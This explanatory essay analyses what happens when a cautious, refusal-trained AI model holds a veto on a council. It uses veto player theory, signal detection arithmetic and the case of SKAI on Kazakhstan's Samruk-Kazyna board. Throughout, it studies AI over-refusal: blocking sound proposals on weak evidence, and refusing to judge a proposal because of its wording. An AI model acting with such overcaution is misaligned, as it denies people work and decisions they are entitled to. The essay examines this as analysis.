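# How adding conservative AI veto holders changes collective decisions

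## Councils, vetoes and refusal-trained AI members

A conservative AI veto holder is an AI model that sits on a decision-making body, can block any proposal, and does so on weaker evidence of harm than the other members require. An organisation might add one to stop dangerous proposals, but the model will also block some acceptable ones, and the people around it may change how they vote or look for ways to avoid its review. Whether the harm prevented outweighs the good lost depends on the voting rule, how the model errs and how often dangerous proposals arise. Researchers have seldom tested AI vetoes directly in groups that mix people and models, so most of the argument rests on the theory of vetoes and the record of human institutions, supplemented by some measurements of language models.

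### Votes, vetoes and advice

A council is a group of people, AI models or both that approves or rejects proposals under a fixed rule. Examples include a company board and a panel of three AI models that must sign off on a software change. A proposal is a specific change put to the council. If the council approves nothing, the status quo continues. The status quo can be dangerous, as when a council blocks repairs to a cracking bridge.

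Most councils pass a proposal if it gets enough approvals. If a council has *n* members, all of whom vote, and a proposal needs *q* approvals, the blocking quorum (the number of objections needed to stop the proposal) is *n* − *q* + 1. A five-person board that decides by majority needs three approvals, so three objections stop a proposal. If the board requires four approvals, two objections are enough. If it requires all five, one objection is enough, so every member has a veto.

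A council can also give a veto to only one member. The council then needs this veto holder's approval for any change (political scientists say "veto player"). Suppose the five-person board adds an AI reviewer and requires approval from both the AI and at least three of the five people. The AI can then block a proposal that all five people want, but it cannot pass one they oppose, because its approval does not count toward the three.

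If the AI instead has an ordinary sixth vote and a proposal needs four approvals out of six, the AI's vote changes the outcome only when exactly three of the five people approve. Voting theorists call such a vote pivotal. With a veto, the AI's objection is pivotal whenever three or more of the people approve.

Advice is formally weaker than a vote or a veto, since an adviser changes the outcome only by changing somebody's mind. Most AI in boardrooms is advisory. International Holding Company, an investment group in Abu Dhabi, created a board observer's post for an AI system called Aiden Insight, which follows discussions and offers analysis and recommendations (Ospanov, 2025, *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*). Lloyds Banking Group reportedly uses an AI agent for agenda planning and analysis before high-level meetings (Birchall, 2026, *Bots in the boardroom*). Advice can still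 become a veto in practice if a board never approves anything its AI adviser warns against.

### How refusal training produces a cautious voter

To build a chat model, developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. At this point it is about as ready to continue a request for a bomb recipe as a request for a soup recipe. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make such answers more likely. For dangerous requests, the good answer is a refusal. Next, human or automated raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one under a written policy, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of the kind of answer they pick. Developers also include harmless requests that merely look dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and reward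 the helpful answer. If this correction falls short, the model refuses acceptable requests, which is called over-refusal.

The caution comes from how heavily training penalizes each kind of error. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the penalty for helping with a harmful request, and *R* the penalty for refusing an acceptable one. Refusing carries the lower expected penalty when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*R*, or *p* > *R*/(*R* + *H*). With equal penalties, the model does best to refuse when the probability of harm is above 50%. If *H* is nine times *R*, that threshold falls to 10%. Put that model on a council with five people who block only when harm is more likely than not, and a proposal with a 20% chance of harm gets five approvals and one block, even though all six members agree on the probability. These numbers are invented, training does not write an explicit threshold into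 a model, and it is an inference that habits learned from chat requests carry over to votes. Omission bias, a preference for not acting that persists even when rewording the question reverses the outcome of not acting, may add to the caution, while a model's tendency to agree with the people it is talking to may reduce it.

### Four answers to a request for a vote

A model asked to vote can approve the proposal, reject it, abstain, or refuse to take part. A model that abstains takes part but gives no verdict, perhaps because the documents do not settle the matter. A refusal can leave the proposal unjudged. For example, if a hospital board asks whether to buy a more secure freezer for virus samples, a model might reply that it cannot help with dangerous pathogens, without assessing the freezer. A rejection is at least some evidence that a proposal is harmful, whereas a refusal may only reflect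 the proposal's wording.

The council's rules determine whether an abstention or a refusal to take part stops a proposal. The example in the table is a board of five people and one AI model, with a proposal that three of the people approve and two reject.

| What the proposal needs | AI approves | AI rejects | AI abstains | AI refuses to take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More votes for than against | Passes | Fails on a tie | Passes | Passes |
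| Four approvals out of six | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| A majority of the people, and no objection from the AI | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| A majority of the people, no objection from the AI, and all six members taking part | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| A majority of the people, and the AI's approval | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |

If the rule is four approvals out of six, the AI has no veto. Its refusal blocks this proposal only because the people are split three to two, and a fourth human approval would carry it. If the rule requires the AI's approval, its refusal to take part is a full veto, even if all five people approve. If the rule requires only the absence of an objection, the AI's silence counts as approval.

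The UN Security Council has also had to decide whether a veto holder blocks a decision by not voting. It lets resolutions pass when a permanent member abstains, although the UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the five permanent members on matters of substance, which seems to mean that an abstention should block. In June 1950, it passed resolutions on Korea while the Soviet Union, a permanent member, was boycotting its meetings.

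A council with an AI member also needs a program to turn the model's text into a vote. If the program blocks a proposal unless it finds the word "approve" in the reply, every refusal and every garbled reply counts as a veto. The same replies count as approvals if the program instead blocks only when it finds "reject". The programmer who picks between these is choosing a voting rule, possibly without realising it. This choice already matters in coding tools, where AI permission checks decide whether an automated action goes ahead.

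### SKAI, an AI director with a vote

An AI system called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) joined the board of Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, on 26 September 2025. The fund controls many of the country's largest companies in oil and gas, uranium, transport and telecommunications. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev put its assets at $96 billion in December 2026, according to *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* (Smolina, 2026). The government is the fund's only shareholder and elects its board.

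Samruk-Kazyna's announcement, *First in the Region* (2025), followed on 2 October and described SKAI as a digital independent member with voting rights. *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (Marabai, 2025) reported that SKAI can vote on strategic and financial decisions. The system runs on Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model, and draws on the board's decisions since 2008.

SKAI's first meeting covered the fund's results for the first nine months of 2025. According to the government's account, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), SKAI reported that purchases from domestic producers had reached 721 billion tenge, 75% more than in the same period of 2024. Birchall reports that Nurlan Zhakupov, then the fund's chief executive, said SKAI "voted on all the items". The government's account doesn't include a vote tally, so it is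 unclear from that account whether SKAI opposed anything.

SKAI has a vote on Samruk-Kazyna's board but no known veto. The board decides by simple majority, according to the chapter *Board of Directors and its Committees* in the fund's 2025 annual report. It had eight members at the end of that year, including SKAI, according to the *Board of Directors* section of the fund's sustainability report. If all eight vote and a proposal needs five approvals, SKAI's vote changes the result only when the other members split four to three in favor, leaving aside any casting vote for the chair. It is also unclear whether SKAI votes cautiously. Samruk-Kazyna reports that SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings held after it joined, but attendance doesn't show how it voted.

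Even the AI member's right to vote is in dispute. Birchall reports that Kazakhstan's financial regulator says the appointment breaches national law. Ospanov, a lawyer at the Central Asian firm Unicase, points out that the law on joint-stock companies allows only a natural person to be a director. When an association of minority shareholders raised the matter, the fund cited a separate statute under which its sole shareholder elects the board. Ospanov finds that answer weak because the provision doesn't settle who may be a director.

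Under the same company law, an absentee decision is valid only if enough ballots arrive in time to form a quorum. The board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 by absentee vote, and Ospanov asks whether a person would have to sign SKAI's ballot and whether the ballot would count. If it does not count, the human members have to make up the quorum among themselves. The law also lets a director who missed a vote, or voted against the decision, challenge it in court if the board broke the required procedure. So an AI member with no veto might still give a human colleague new grounds to challenge a decision.

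SKAI's seat remains an experiment, described as "an additional member on a pilot basis" in a Hong Kong stock-exchange filing by Kazakhstan's national railway, in a chapter that includes *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*. The railway applied to list at the end of June 2026, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Nurlan Zhakupov Meets with Representatives of HKEX and CICC*. The fund's leadership has since changed. Investigators detained Zhakupov on 11 November on suspicion of a corruption-related offence, Smolina reports, and a new chief executive, Zhenis Kassymbek, took over on 1 December to lead an overhaul of the fund, after which SKAI's place is uncertain.

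Mark Freebairn of the search firm Odgers told Birchall that he knows of boards that have given an AI system a seat and a vote, but that the practice is "very uncommon". Pippa Begg, whose company sells AI software to boards, called giving AI a formal legal vote "a dangerous leap".

### A board of five and 1,000 proposals

An invented example illustrates what a veto would add. A company's five-person board reviews 1,000 proposed changes a year, such as new suppliers, software releases and product alterations. Of these, 20 would do harm and 980 are sound, but nobody can tell in advance which. The board decides by majority. It blocks 60% of the harmful proposals (its catch rate) and 2% of the sound ones (its false-block rate).

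| | Harmful | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Blocked by the board | 12 | about 20 | about 32 |
| Approved by the board | 8 | about 960 | about 968 |

Eight harmful changes get through each year. The board also blocks more sound proposals than harmful ones, despite its low false-block rate, because sound proposals outnumber harmful ones 49 to 1.

The company now adds an AI reviewer and requires its approval as well as the board's. The AI cannot pass anything the board has blocked, so its vote matters only for the roughly 968 proposals the board would have passed. The company benefits when the AI blocks any of the 8 harmful proposals in that group and loses out when it blocks any of the 960 sound ones. Testing the AI by itself will not show how many of the 8 it would block, because the harmful proposals it detects may be the same 12 the board already blocks.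 Both counts assume that the five board members keep voting as they did before the AI was added.

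## How an added veto limits what a council can change

The company in the last example wanted to separate harmful proposals from sound ones. Council members can also agree about what a proposal would do but disagree about how far to go. Veto player theory covers this kind of disagreement. The political scientist George Tsebelis set it out in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) to compare governments with different parties, chambers and presidents. The theory represents each proposal as a point on one or more scales. The winset is the set of points that could replace the status quo under the council's decision rule. Tsebelis used its size to measure how open a system is to change. A small winset rules out large changes, and an empty one rules out any change.

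### Five members and a lake

Suppose a five-person town council sets the level of a lake behind a dam, in centimetres above its usual mark. The status quo is 0, and the members' ideal levels are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Each member votes for whichever level is nearer to their ideal. The member with ideal 2 prefers anything between 0 and 4 to the status quo, since 0 and 4 are equally far from 2. In general, if the status quo is *s*, a member whose ideal *x* is above it accepts levels between *s* and 2*x* − *s*. The five members' upper limits are therefore 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. A member is indifferent at their exact limit, so a proposal must be below it to win their vote.

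Under majority rule, a proposal needs three approvals. The members with ideals of 6, 8 and 10 would approve a level of 11, but only two members would approve a level of 13. The winset runs from 0 to 12.

Now the town gives a veto to an AI model whose ideal rise is 1, perhaps because the model is more cautious about flooding. The AI accepts nothing above 2, so the winset shrinks to a sixth of its former length. The AI blocks a rise of 3, even though all five people would prefer it to no rise. An AI with ideal 0 would block every change because it already has the level it prefers.

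An AI with ideal 3 would halve the winset under majority rule, but its veto is redundant if the five people decide by unanimity. The member with ideal 2 already rejects anything above 4, and the AI would accept anything up to 6, so it never blocks a proposal that would otherwise have passed.

| Status quo | Rule for the five people | Levels that can pass without the AI | AI's ideal | Levels that can pass with the AI's veto |
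|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Majority | 0 to 12 | 3 | 0 to 6 |
| 0 | Majority | 0 to 12 | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 0 | Majority | 0 to 12 | 0 | None |
| 0 | Unanimity | 0 to 4 | 3 | 0 to 4 |
| −10 | Majority | −10 to 22 | 1 | −10 to 12 |

### Number, distance and cohesion

Adding a veto holder can shrink the winset or leave it unchanged, but can never enlarge it, because any proposal that satisfies six veto holders also satisfies any five of them. The European Union made the opposite change. Its member governments had in practice decided by unanimity, which gave each of them a veto, until a treaty signed in the 1980s introduced qualified majority voting. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) reports that hundreds of pieces of legislation followed and that the single market was complete within five years.

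The distance between veto holders matters more than their number. Two veto holders with ideal levels of 4 and 6 can agree on any level up to 8. If the first ideal drops to 1, they can agree only on levels up to 2. If it drops to −1, on the other side of the status quo, they can't agree on any change, because one wants the lake lower and the other wants it higher.

Cohesion applies to a veto holder that is itself a group, such as a parliament or a panel of AI models voting by majority. Suppose the lake council also sets a repair budget, so that each proposal combines a level and a sum of money. Different majorities can now form around different packages, and the more a group's members disagree, the more packages some majority tends to accept. Tsebelis measures this with the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line with a majority of members on each side, counting those on the line.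 If the yolk has radius *r* and its centre is a distance *d* from the status quo, every package that could pass lies within *d* + 2*r* of that centre. A less cohesive group has a larger yolk, so the outer bound on what it might accept is wider. On a single scale with an odd number of members, the yolk is a point at the middle member's ideal, so cohesion plays no part in the lake council's majority votes.

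Cohesion has the opposite effect when the rule requires more than a simple majority. If the lake council needs four approvals out of five, the member with ideal 4 becomes decisive and the limit falls from 12 to 8. If the members' ideals were closer together, at 5, 5.5, 6, 6.5 and 7, the limit would fall only to 11. So a high threshold already rules out many of the changes a divided council could make, which leaves fewer for a cautious AI to block.

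### When a new veto changes nothing

A new veto holder has no effect if its ideal lies among those of the existing veto holders. Tsebelis calls this absorption. On one scale, the new ideal must lie between those of the two most extreme existing veto holders. On two or more scales, it must lie inside the region that the existing ideals enclose, such as the triangle formed by three of them.

Suppose the newcomer is inside the region enclosed by the existing veto holders, and prefers the status quo to a proposal that all of them prefer. The line midway between the proposal and the status quo, at right angles to the segment joining them, separates everyone nearer to the proposal from everyone nearer to the status quo. The existing veto holders must all be on the proposal's side, and the newcomer on the other. But the region they enclose is then entirely on the proposal's side, so the newcomer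 cannot be inside it, which contradicts the assumption.

In France, for example, a president from the same political camp as the parliamentary majority adds no effective veto. But when a right-wing majority tried to legislate by government ordinance, the Socialist president François Mitterrand refused to sign, and the government had to pass the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws.

A new veto holder is absorbed only if its ideal lies among those of existing veto holders, not just among those of ordinary members. An AI with ideal 3 lies between the lake council's members, but under majority rule none of them has a veto, and the council acts like a single veto holder with ideal 6. The AI's ideal is well away from 6, so the AI is not absorbed, and its veto cuts the winset from 12 to 6. An organisation that chooses a model for its moderate views can therefore still lose half the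 range of changes it could make.

The rule also implies that giving vetoes to three copies of one model is no more restrictive than giving a veto to one, provided that the copies have identical preferences and vote consistently. Real models, unlike the members in this theory, can misjudge a proposal, and copies that err on different occasions would together block more proposals than a single copy would.

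### Who makes the proposals

The winset contains every change that could pass, but the proposer strongly influences which one does. A member who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer picks the point in the winset nearest to their own ideal. Without an AI, the member with ideal 10 would propose and get 10, and the member with ideal 2 would propose and get 2.

When the AI with ideal 1 is added, both proposers propose a level just below 2. The veto removes nearly all the advantage of proposing, but it does not give the AI its ideal level. To get that, the AI would have to be the proposer. It could then offer 1, and all five people would accept because each prefers 1 to 0. Tsebelis draws the same distinction between the US Congress, which writes bills, and the president, who can mostly only accept or veto them, and concludes that Congress has more power over legislation.

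A cautious veto also gives more power to whoever carries out the council's decisions. Suppose the dam's operator interprets a vague standing order loosely and lets the lake settle at 4. A majority of the council wants it higher and the AI wants it lower, so no proposal to change it can pass. The same is true of any level the operator might choose between 1 and 6. Tsebelis argues that courts and civil servants gain this kind of freedom when a political system has many veto players, and cites the US Supreme Court's rulings on school desegregation as an example. Adding an AI veto to control risk might therefore leave more of the risky decisions to staff whom the council cannot correct.

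### When the status quo gets worse

So far the lake has stayed at its usual level whenever the council failed to agree. Now suppose a dry summer will lower the lake to 10 centimetres below the mark if the council approves nothing. The AI with ideal 1 is now 11 centimetres from the status quo, so it accepts anything up to 12, a range that includes every member's ideal. If the member with ideal 10 makes the proposal, the council adopts 10, as it would have without the AI.

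The AI still has some influence, because the majority alone could have gone as high as 22. The result also depends on each member disliking an outcome above its ideal as much as one equally far below it. An AI that feared floods much more than drought would set its limit below 12, but that limit would still rise as the drought got worse.

Whether it is good to make change difficult therefore depends on what happens if the council changes nothing. Tsebelis does not favor either stability or flexibility in general, but notes that a system needs to be decisive when the default is worse than the old status quo. This is usually the case in a crisis. On this account, even a very cautious veto holder should become more accommodating when the council most needs to act.

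### Objecting to an outcome or to an act

The AI in the dry summer became more accommodating because it compared the outcome of the proposal with the outcome of doing nothing. An outcome-based objection, that a proposal would leave us worse off than doing nothing, disappears once doing nothing becomes bad enough. An act-based objection is disapproval of the kind of action proposed, so it doesn't depend on how bad the status quo is.

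If engineers propose to blast a relief channel beside the dam, an outcome-based AI rejects the plan while the dam is sound and approves it when the dam is about to burst. An AI that objects to any use of explosives rejects it in both cases.

An AI that refuses to raise the lake by more than 2 centimetres in one decision can vote the same way for years as an AI whose ideal level is 1. When the status quo is 0, both accept any level up to 2, so a voting record from normal times would not reveal which of them was on the council. When the status quo is −10, the first accepts nothing above −8, while the second accepts anything up to 12.

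Veto player theory assumes that members compare outcomes, but Tsebelis also considers "anti-system" parties, which vote against every government proposal whatever it contains. Suppose the lake council adds such a member with an ordinary sixth vote, and a proposal needs four approvals out of six. Four of the original five must now agree, which lowers the limit from 12 to 8. If the new member has a veto instead, the winset is permanently empty. A model that refuses to take part can have a similar effect if the rule counts all members, not just those who vote. Tsebelis calculates that when a third of a parliament is absent, a requirement for half of all members becomes a requirement for three quarters of those present.

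The way developers train refusals suggests that much of a refusal-trained model's objection to council proposals will be act-based. The training penalty for a needless refusal reflects the loss to a user who went without an answer, and it need not grow with the damage a council would suffer by not acting.

The model in the earlier example blocks any proposal with more than a 10% chance of harm. If the status quo deteriorated until blocking a sound proposal did as much damage as approving a harmful one, a reviewer that compares outcomes would raise its threshold to 50% and approve a proposal with a 20% chance of harm. A model that kept its trained threshold would still block that proposal.

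A language model can, however, read a description of the status quo, reason about what will happen if the council does nothing, and change its answer. Developers can also reward that reasoning in training. Most likely, a model would refuse based on the act itself in areas where training allowed no exceptions, such as weapons, and compare outcomes elsewhere. A general preference for inaction would make it block more often. This is an inference from how developers train models to answer chat requests. An organisation could test it before handing over a veto by giving the model the same proposal several times and changing only the description of what happens if nobody acts.

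### Tests on European governments

The main evidence for the theory comes from legislatures. In *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, Tsebelis (1999) examined laws and government decrees on working time and working conditions in 15 West European countries between 1981 and 1991. Most of these countries had coalition governments, and he treated each governing party as a veto player. He used experts' ratings to place the parties on a left–right scale, then compared the distance between the most extreme veto players with the number of significant laws each government produced.

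Governments with a wider ideological range produced fewer significant laws, as the theory predicts. Governments also produced more of these laws if they lasted longer or differed more from their predecessors. The effect of ideological range was modest. On average, the most divided government passed about one labour law fewer than a single-party government, according to Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*. Ganghof adds that the result depends heavily on four exceptional governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom, three of which had been in office for a very long time. Without these four, the relationship would not be statistically significant.

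Tsebelis's study had covered 75 laws. *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* (Angelova, Bäck and colleagues, 2017) later covered about 5,600 reforms of welfare, labour, tax and economic policy in 13 countries over 20 years, drawn from more than 1,000 country reports. It found no effect of ideological range on the number of reforms across all governments taken together, but it did find one in minimal winning cabinets, which are coalitions that would lose their majority if any party left. As the range in these cabinets went from its lowest to its highest value, the predicted number of reforms fell from about 21 a year to 14.

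That pattern makes sense if the theory is right about vetoes but Tsebelis counted too many of them. In a minimal winning cabinet, every party can stop a law. A coalition with votes to spare can pass a law over one partner's objection, and a minority government needs opposition votes that a count of governing parties leaves out. The evidence therefore supports the claim that distance between real veto holders reduces change, at least for coalition governments, but it isn't direct evidence about AI.

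### Finding the veto holders and what they want

Ganghof raised this difficulty in 2003 as part of a broader criticism. He argues that people with a veto will obviously use it to further their interests, but that it is hard to establish who has an effective veto and what they want. Researchers with enough freedom in answering those questions can nearly always construct an explanation that fits.

His example of a hidden veto is Germany's Constitutional Court. Tsebelis expected courts to be absorbed in most cases, since parties choose judges whose positions they know. German parties and judges agreed on the principle that different kinds of income should be taxed equally. But the parties also had to consider budgets and elections and regularly favoured unequal taxes, while the judges needed a legally defensible position. The court became a crucial veto player in tax policy. The same could happen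 to a company that selects a model because its stated goals match the board's, since the winset depends on agreement about proposals, which shared goals do not guarantee.

Two holders of the same formal veto may also use it differently. An opposition party might reject a bill that it mildly prefers to the status quo, because helping the government would lose it votes. Ganghof expresses this as a sacrifice ratio, the largest distance from its ideal that a party will accept divided by the distance between its ideal and the status quo. In the lake example every member has a ratio of one. If the AI with ideal 1 had a ratio of 0.6, it would accept only levels between 0.4 and 1.6, instead of anything up to 2. A model that approved only clear improvements would behave the same way, even though it doesn't depend on votes.

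More restrictive vetoes may also be less likely to last. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) found that restrictive institutional vetoes, such as those of upper houses, were more likely to be weakened or abolished unless the same political forces consistently controlled both chambers.

Tsebelis had defended his way of counting before Ganghof wrote. He argued that a government suffers politically if it ignores a coalition partner, even one whose votes it does not need, so every governing party has a veto in practice. Minority governments are usually near the political centre and control the agenda, so they can find support on either side. Angelova and colleagues' results count against this defence as a general rule. Other researchers have refined the theory. *Constraining Ministerial Power* (Becher 2009) added the assumption that ministers control the proposals in their own field, and found that veto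 players limited how far ministers could move labour policy towards their party's goals.

Ganghof's objection about preferences is harder to answer. Researchers cannot observe what a party wants on a specific bill, so they either infer it from the party's behaviour, which is also what they are trying to explain, or use a crude left–right score. Ganghof suspects that if Tsebelis's test had failed, readers would have blamed the score and kept the theory. Angelova and colleagues improved on fixed expert ratings by using election manifestos, which let a party's measured position change over time, but manifestos still only roughly indicate how a party will vote on a particular reform.

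Part of this problem is easier with an AI veto holder. A company's rules can state exactly when the model's approval is necessary, although a veto that managers routinely override is not effective. The company can also test the model on hundreds of invented proposals before it joins the council, to find the limits of what it will approve. No researcher could do that with a coalition party. The results would hold only for the model and instructions tested, and an update to either could change those limits even if the council's rules stayed the same.

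## How an added veto trades missed harms for blocked good proposals

The members of the lake council disagreed because they wanted different water levels. Members who want the same outcome can still disagree about a proposal, because each sees imperfect evidence and may read it differently. Adding a veto holder to such a council stops more harmful proposals but also blocks more sound ones. The number of sound proposals blocked for each harmful one stopped depends on how well the new veto holder tells the two apart, how many harmful proposals are left for it to find, and whether it makes the same mistakes as the existing members.

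### Better reviewers and stricter reviewers

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a reviewer can tell harmful proposals from sound ones and how readily it objects. Researchers first used the theory to measure the acuity of military radar operators and later applied it to medical diagnosis, weather forecasting and quality control, according to *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012).

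Suppose a reviewer gives every proposal a suspicion score and objects when the score is above a threshold. Harmful proposals tend to score higher, but the scores overlap. A sound proposal from an unknown supplier might score higher than a harmful one from a trusted supplier. If the reviewer lowers its threshold, it catches more harmful proposals and also blocks more sound ones.

In the standard model, the scores of sound proposals form a bell curve, and the scores of harmful proposals form another of the same width, higher on the scale. The distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, is called *d′* ("d-prime"). Reviewers who are better at telling harmful proposals from sound ones have a higher *d′*, and stricter reviewers use a lower threshold for blocking.

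In the example company, which reviews 1,000 proposals a year, the five-person board catches 60% of the harmful proposals and blocks 2% of the sound ones. Suppose the AI reviewer alone would catch 80% of the harmful proposals and block 5% of the sound ones. The model converts these rates into the following values, with thresholds measured from the centre of the sound proposals.

| Reviewer | *d′* | Threshold | Catch rate | False-block rate |
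|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 2.31 | 2.05 | 60% | 2% |
| Board with a lower threshold | 2.31 | 1.47 | 80% | 7.1% |
| AI | 2.49 | 1.64 | 80% | 5% |

The AI is slightly better than the board at telling harmful proposals from sound ones, and much stricter. Most of its higher catch rate comes from this strictness. The board could also catch 80% of harmful proposals by lowering its threshold for blocking, but it would then block 7.1% of sound proposals, compared with the AI's 5%.

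A catch rate alone is little evidence of how good a reviewer is, because a model that rejected everything would catch every harmful proposal. Human experts also differ in both their accuracy and how readily they give a particular answer. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2021), in *Pooling decisions decreases variation in response bias and accuracy*, found this to be typical of professionals in cancer diagnostics, fingerprint analysis and forecasting.

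### The threshold that minimises cost

The threshold from refusal training, *R*/(*R* + *H*), also minimises a council's expected loss if *R* is the loss from a false block and *H* the loss from a missed harm. Equivalently, a reviewer should block when the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm is above *R*/*H*.

Those odds depend partly on how common harmful proposals are and partly on the evidence about this one. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of seeing that evidence if the proposal is harmful, divided by the probability of seeing it if the proposal is sound. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The reviewer should therefore block when

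likelihood ratio > (cost of a false block ÷ cost of a missed harm) × (share of sound proposals ÷ share of harmful proposals).

The company receives 49 sound proposals for each harmful one. If missing a harmful proposal is as bad as blocking a sound one, a reviewer should block only when the evidence is more than 49 times as likely for a harmful proposal as for a sound one. If a miss is 49 times as bad, the reviewer should block whenever the evidence is more likely for a harmful proposal than for a sound one.

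Given a reviewer's threshold, the formula also shows how bad a missed harm must be, relative to a false block, for that threshold to be right. The board's threshold, where the likelihood ratio is about 8, is right if a missed harm is about 6 times as bad as a false block. The AI's threshold, where the ratio is about 2.7, is right if a missed harm is about 18 times as bad.

A model could also be too strict for a company that weighs missed harms against blocked good proposals the same way the model's developer does. The model learns its threshold for objecting from the requests in its training data. If harmful requests are more common there than among the company's proposals, the model will object on evidence that is too weak for its new job. This follows from the formula if the model doesn't adjust to its new setting. Telling the model how rare harmful proposals are might help.

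### When one objection is enough

If any reviewer can block a proposal, a harmful one gets through only when every reviewer misses it. Likewise, a sound one survives only when nobody objects. Let *c*₁, *c*₂, … *cₙ* be the reviewers' catch rates and *f*₁, *f*₂, … *fₙ* their false-block rates. If the reviewers err independently, then

council's catch rate = 1 − (1 − *c*₁)(1 − *c*₂) … (1 − *cₙ*)

council's false-block rate = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) … (1 − *fₙ*).

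Independence here means that a harmful proposal missed by one reviewer is no more or less likely than other harmful proposals to be missed by another reviewer, and that the same is true of sound proposals that are wrongly blocked.

The company's board decides by majority, so it counts as one reviewer. With the AI's veto, the catch rate is 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 92%, and the false-block rate is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 6.9%. The last column of the table adds a second AI with the same rates and independent errors. The fractions are averages over many years.

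| | Board alone | Board and one AI veto | Board and two AI vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 60% | 92% | 98.4% |
| False-block rate | 2% | 6.9% | 11.6% |
| Harmful proposals approved, out of 20 | 8 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Sound proposals blocked, out of 980 | 20 | 68 | 113 |
| Extra sound proposals lost per extra harm stopped | – | 7.5 | 36 |

Adding the first AI veto holder stops 6.4 more harms a year but blocks about 48 more sound proposals, or 7.5 for each harm stopped. The veto is therefore worth adding if a missed harm is more than 7.5 times as bad as losing a typical sound proposal, and how bad that loss is varies widely between councils. Making the board stricter instead would be a worse trade, because to stop 92% of harms alone it would have to block 18.4% of sound proposals, or about 180 a year.

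The second AI stops only 1.3 more harms and blocks about 46 more sound proposals, or 36 per harm stopped. This ratio rises with each added reviewer because each one works on what the others have let through. The board approves 120 sound proposals for every harmful one. An AI is 16 times as likely to object to a harmful proposal as to a sound one (80% against 5%), so the first AI blocks 120 ÷ 16 = 7.5 sound proposals for each harmful one. Among the proposals it lets through, the ratio of sound to harmful is about 570 to 1, so the second AI blocks 570 ÷ 16, or about 36, sound proposals for each harmful one. A third AI would block about 169. An added AI that made exactly the same errors as the first would have no effect, because it would object only to proposals the first had already blocked.

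An AI whose threshold is right for working alone will veto too readily alongside a board. Suppose a missed harm is 18 times as bad as a false block, and the AI's threshold is set correctly for a sole reviewer. Alongside the board, the AI's veto changes the outcome only for proposals the board approves. Sound proposals outnumber harmful ones by 120 to 1 in that group, compared with 49 to 1 among all proposals, so the AI should require evidence of harm about two and a half times as strong before vetoing. In the bell-curve model, it would then catch 68% of harmful proposals and wrongly block 2.2% of sound ones. Each year, the company would suffer about one more harm and keep 26 more sound proposals than under the original threshold.

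The number of sound proposals blocked for each harm prevented also depends heavily on how common harmful proposals are. The first AI would block 1.4 sound proposals per harm prevented if 100 of the 1,000 proposals were harmful, and 76 if only 2 were.

All these figures assume that the AI's errors are independent of the board's. Without that assumption, the AI could catch anywhere from 4 to all 8 of the harmful proposals that the board misses, since it catches 16 of the 20 and at most 12 of those are ones the board also catches. Similarly, it could add anywhere from 29 to 49 false blocks. The AI could therefore block as few as about 4 or as many as about 12 more sound proposals for each additional harmful one it stops. The company could narrow this range by giving the AI old proposals that the board approved and counting how many of those that later caused harm it would have blocked.

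### How many objections it should take

A council with several reviewers can require more than one of them to object before it blocks a proposal. The next table shows five independent reviewers, each with the AI's rates of 80% and 5%, under every possible blocking quorum, from one reviewer to all five.

| Objections needed to block | Catch rate | False-block rate | Harmful proposals approved, out of 20 | Sound proposals blocked, out of 980 |
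|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 22.6% | 0.01 | 222 |
| 2 | 99.3% | 2.3% | 0.1 | 22 |
| 3 | 94.2% | 0.1% | 1.2 | 1 |
| 4 | 73.7% | Under 0.01% | 5.3 | Under 0.1 |
| 5 | 32.8% | Under 0.01% | 13.4 | Under 0.01 |

Letting one objection block a proposal, instead of requiring two, stops about one more harm every eight years but blocks 200 more sound proposals every year. One objection is the best rule only if a missed harm is more than about 1,560 times as bad as a false block. Requiring two is best when that ratio is between 21 and 1,560, and a simple majority is best for most ratios below 21. Requiring a second objection helps so much because two independent reviewers are rarely wrong about the same sound proposal, but at least two of the five often notice a harmful one.

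In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1984) compared two extremes, hierarchies in which a project must win approval at every level and polyarchies in which any unit can approve it. They judged the conditions that favour polyarchies to be more plausible than those that favour hierarchies. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) added committees that can require any number of approvals. The members share the same goals but make mistakes, and they all have one fixed probability of approving a good project and another of approving a bad one.

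Requiring more approvals always reduces the number of both bad and good projects accepted. Sah and Stiglitz showed that the best number of approvals rises as the pool of projects gets worse. A simple majority is best when members are equally likely to make either error and the average project would break even. As members' judgement improves, the best rule moves closer to a simple majority, at least when the two errors are equally likely.

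They also found that as a committee grows, the best number of required approvals grows too, but by less than the number of new members, so the number of objections needed to block should also rise. A council that adds AI reviewers and gives each one a veto keeps that number at one, however many reviewers it has. If 14 independent reviewers each wrongly block 5% of sound proposals, and one objection is enough to block, the council would reject 51% of sound proposals.

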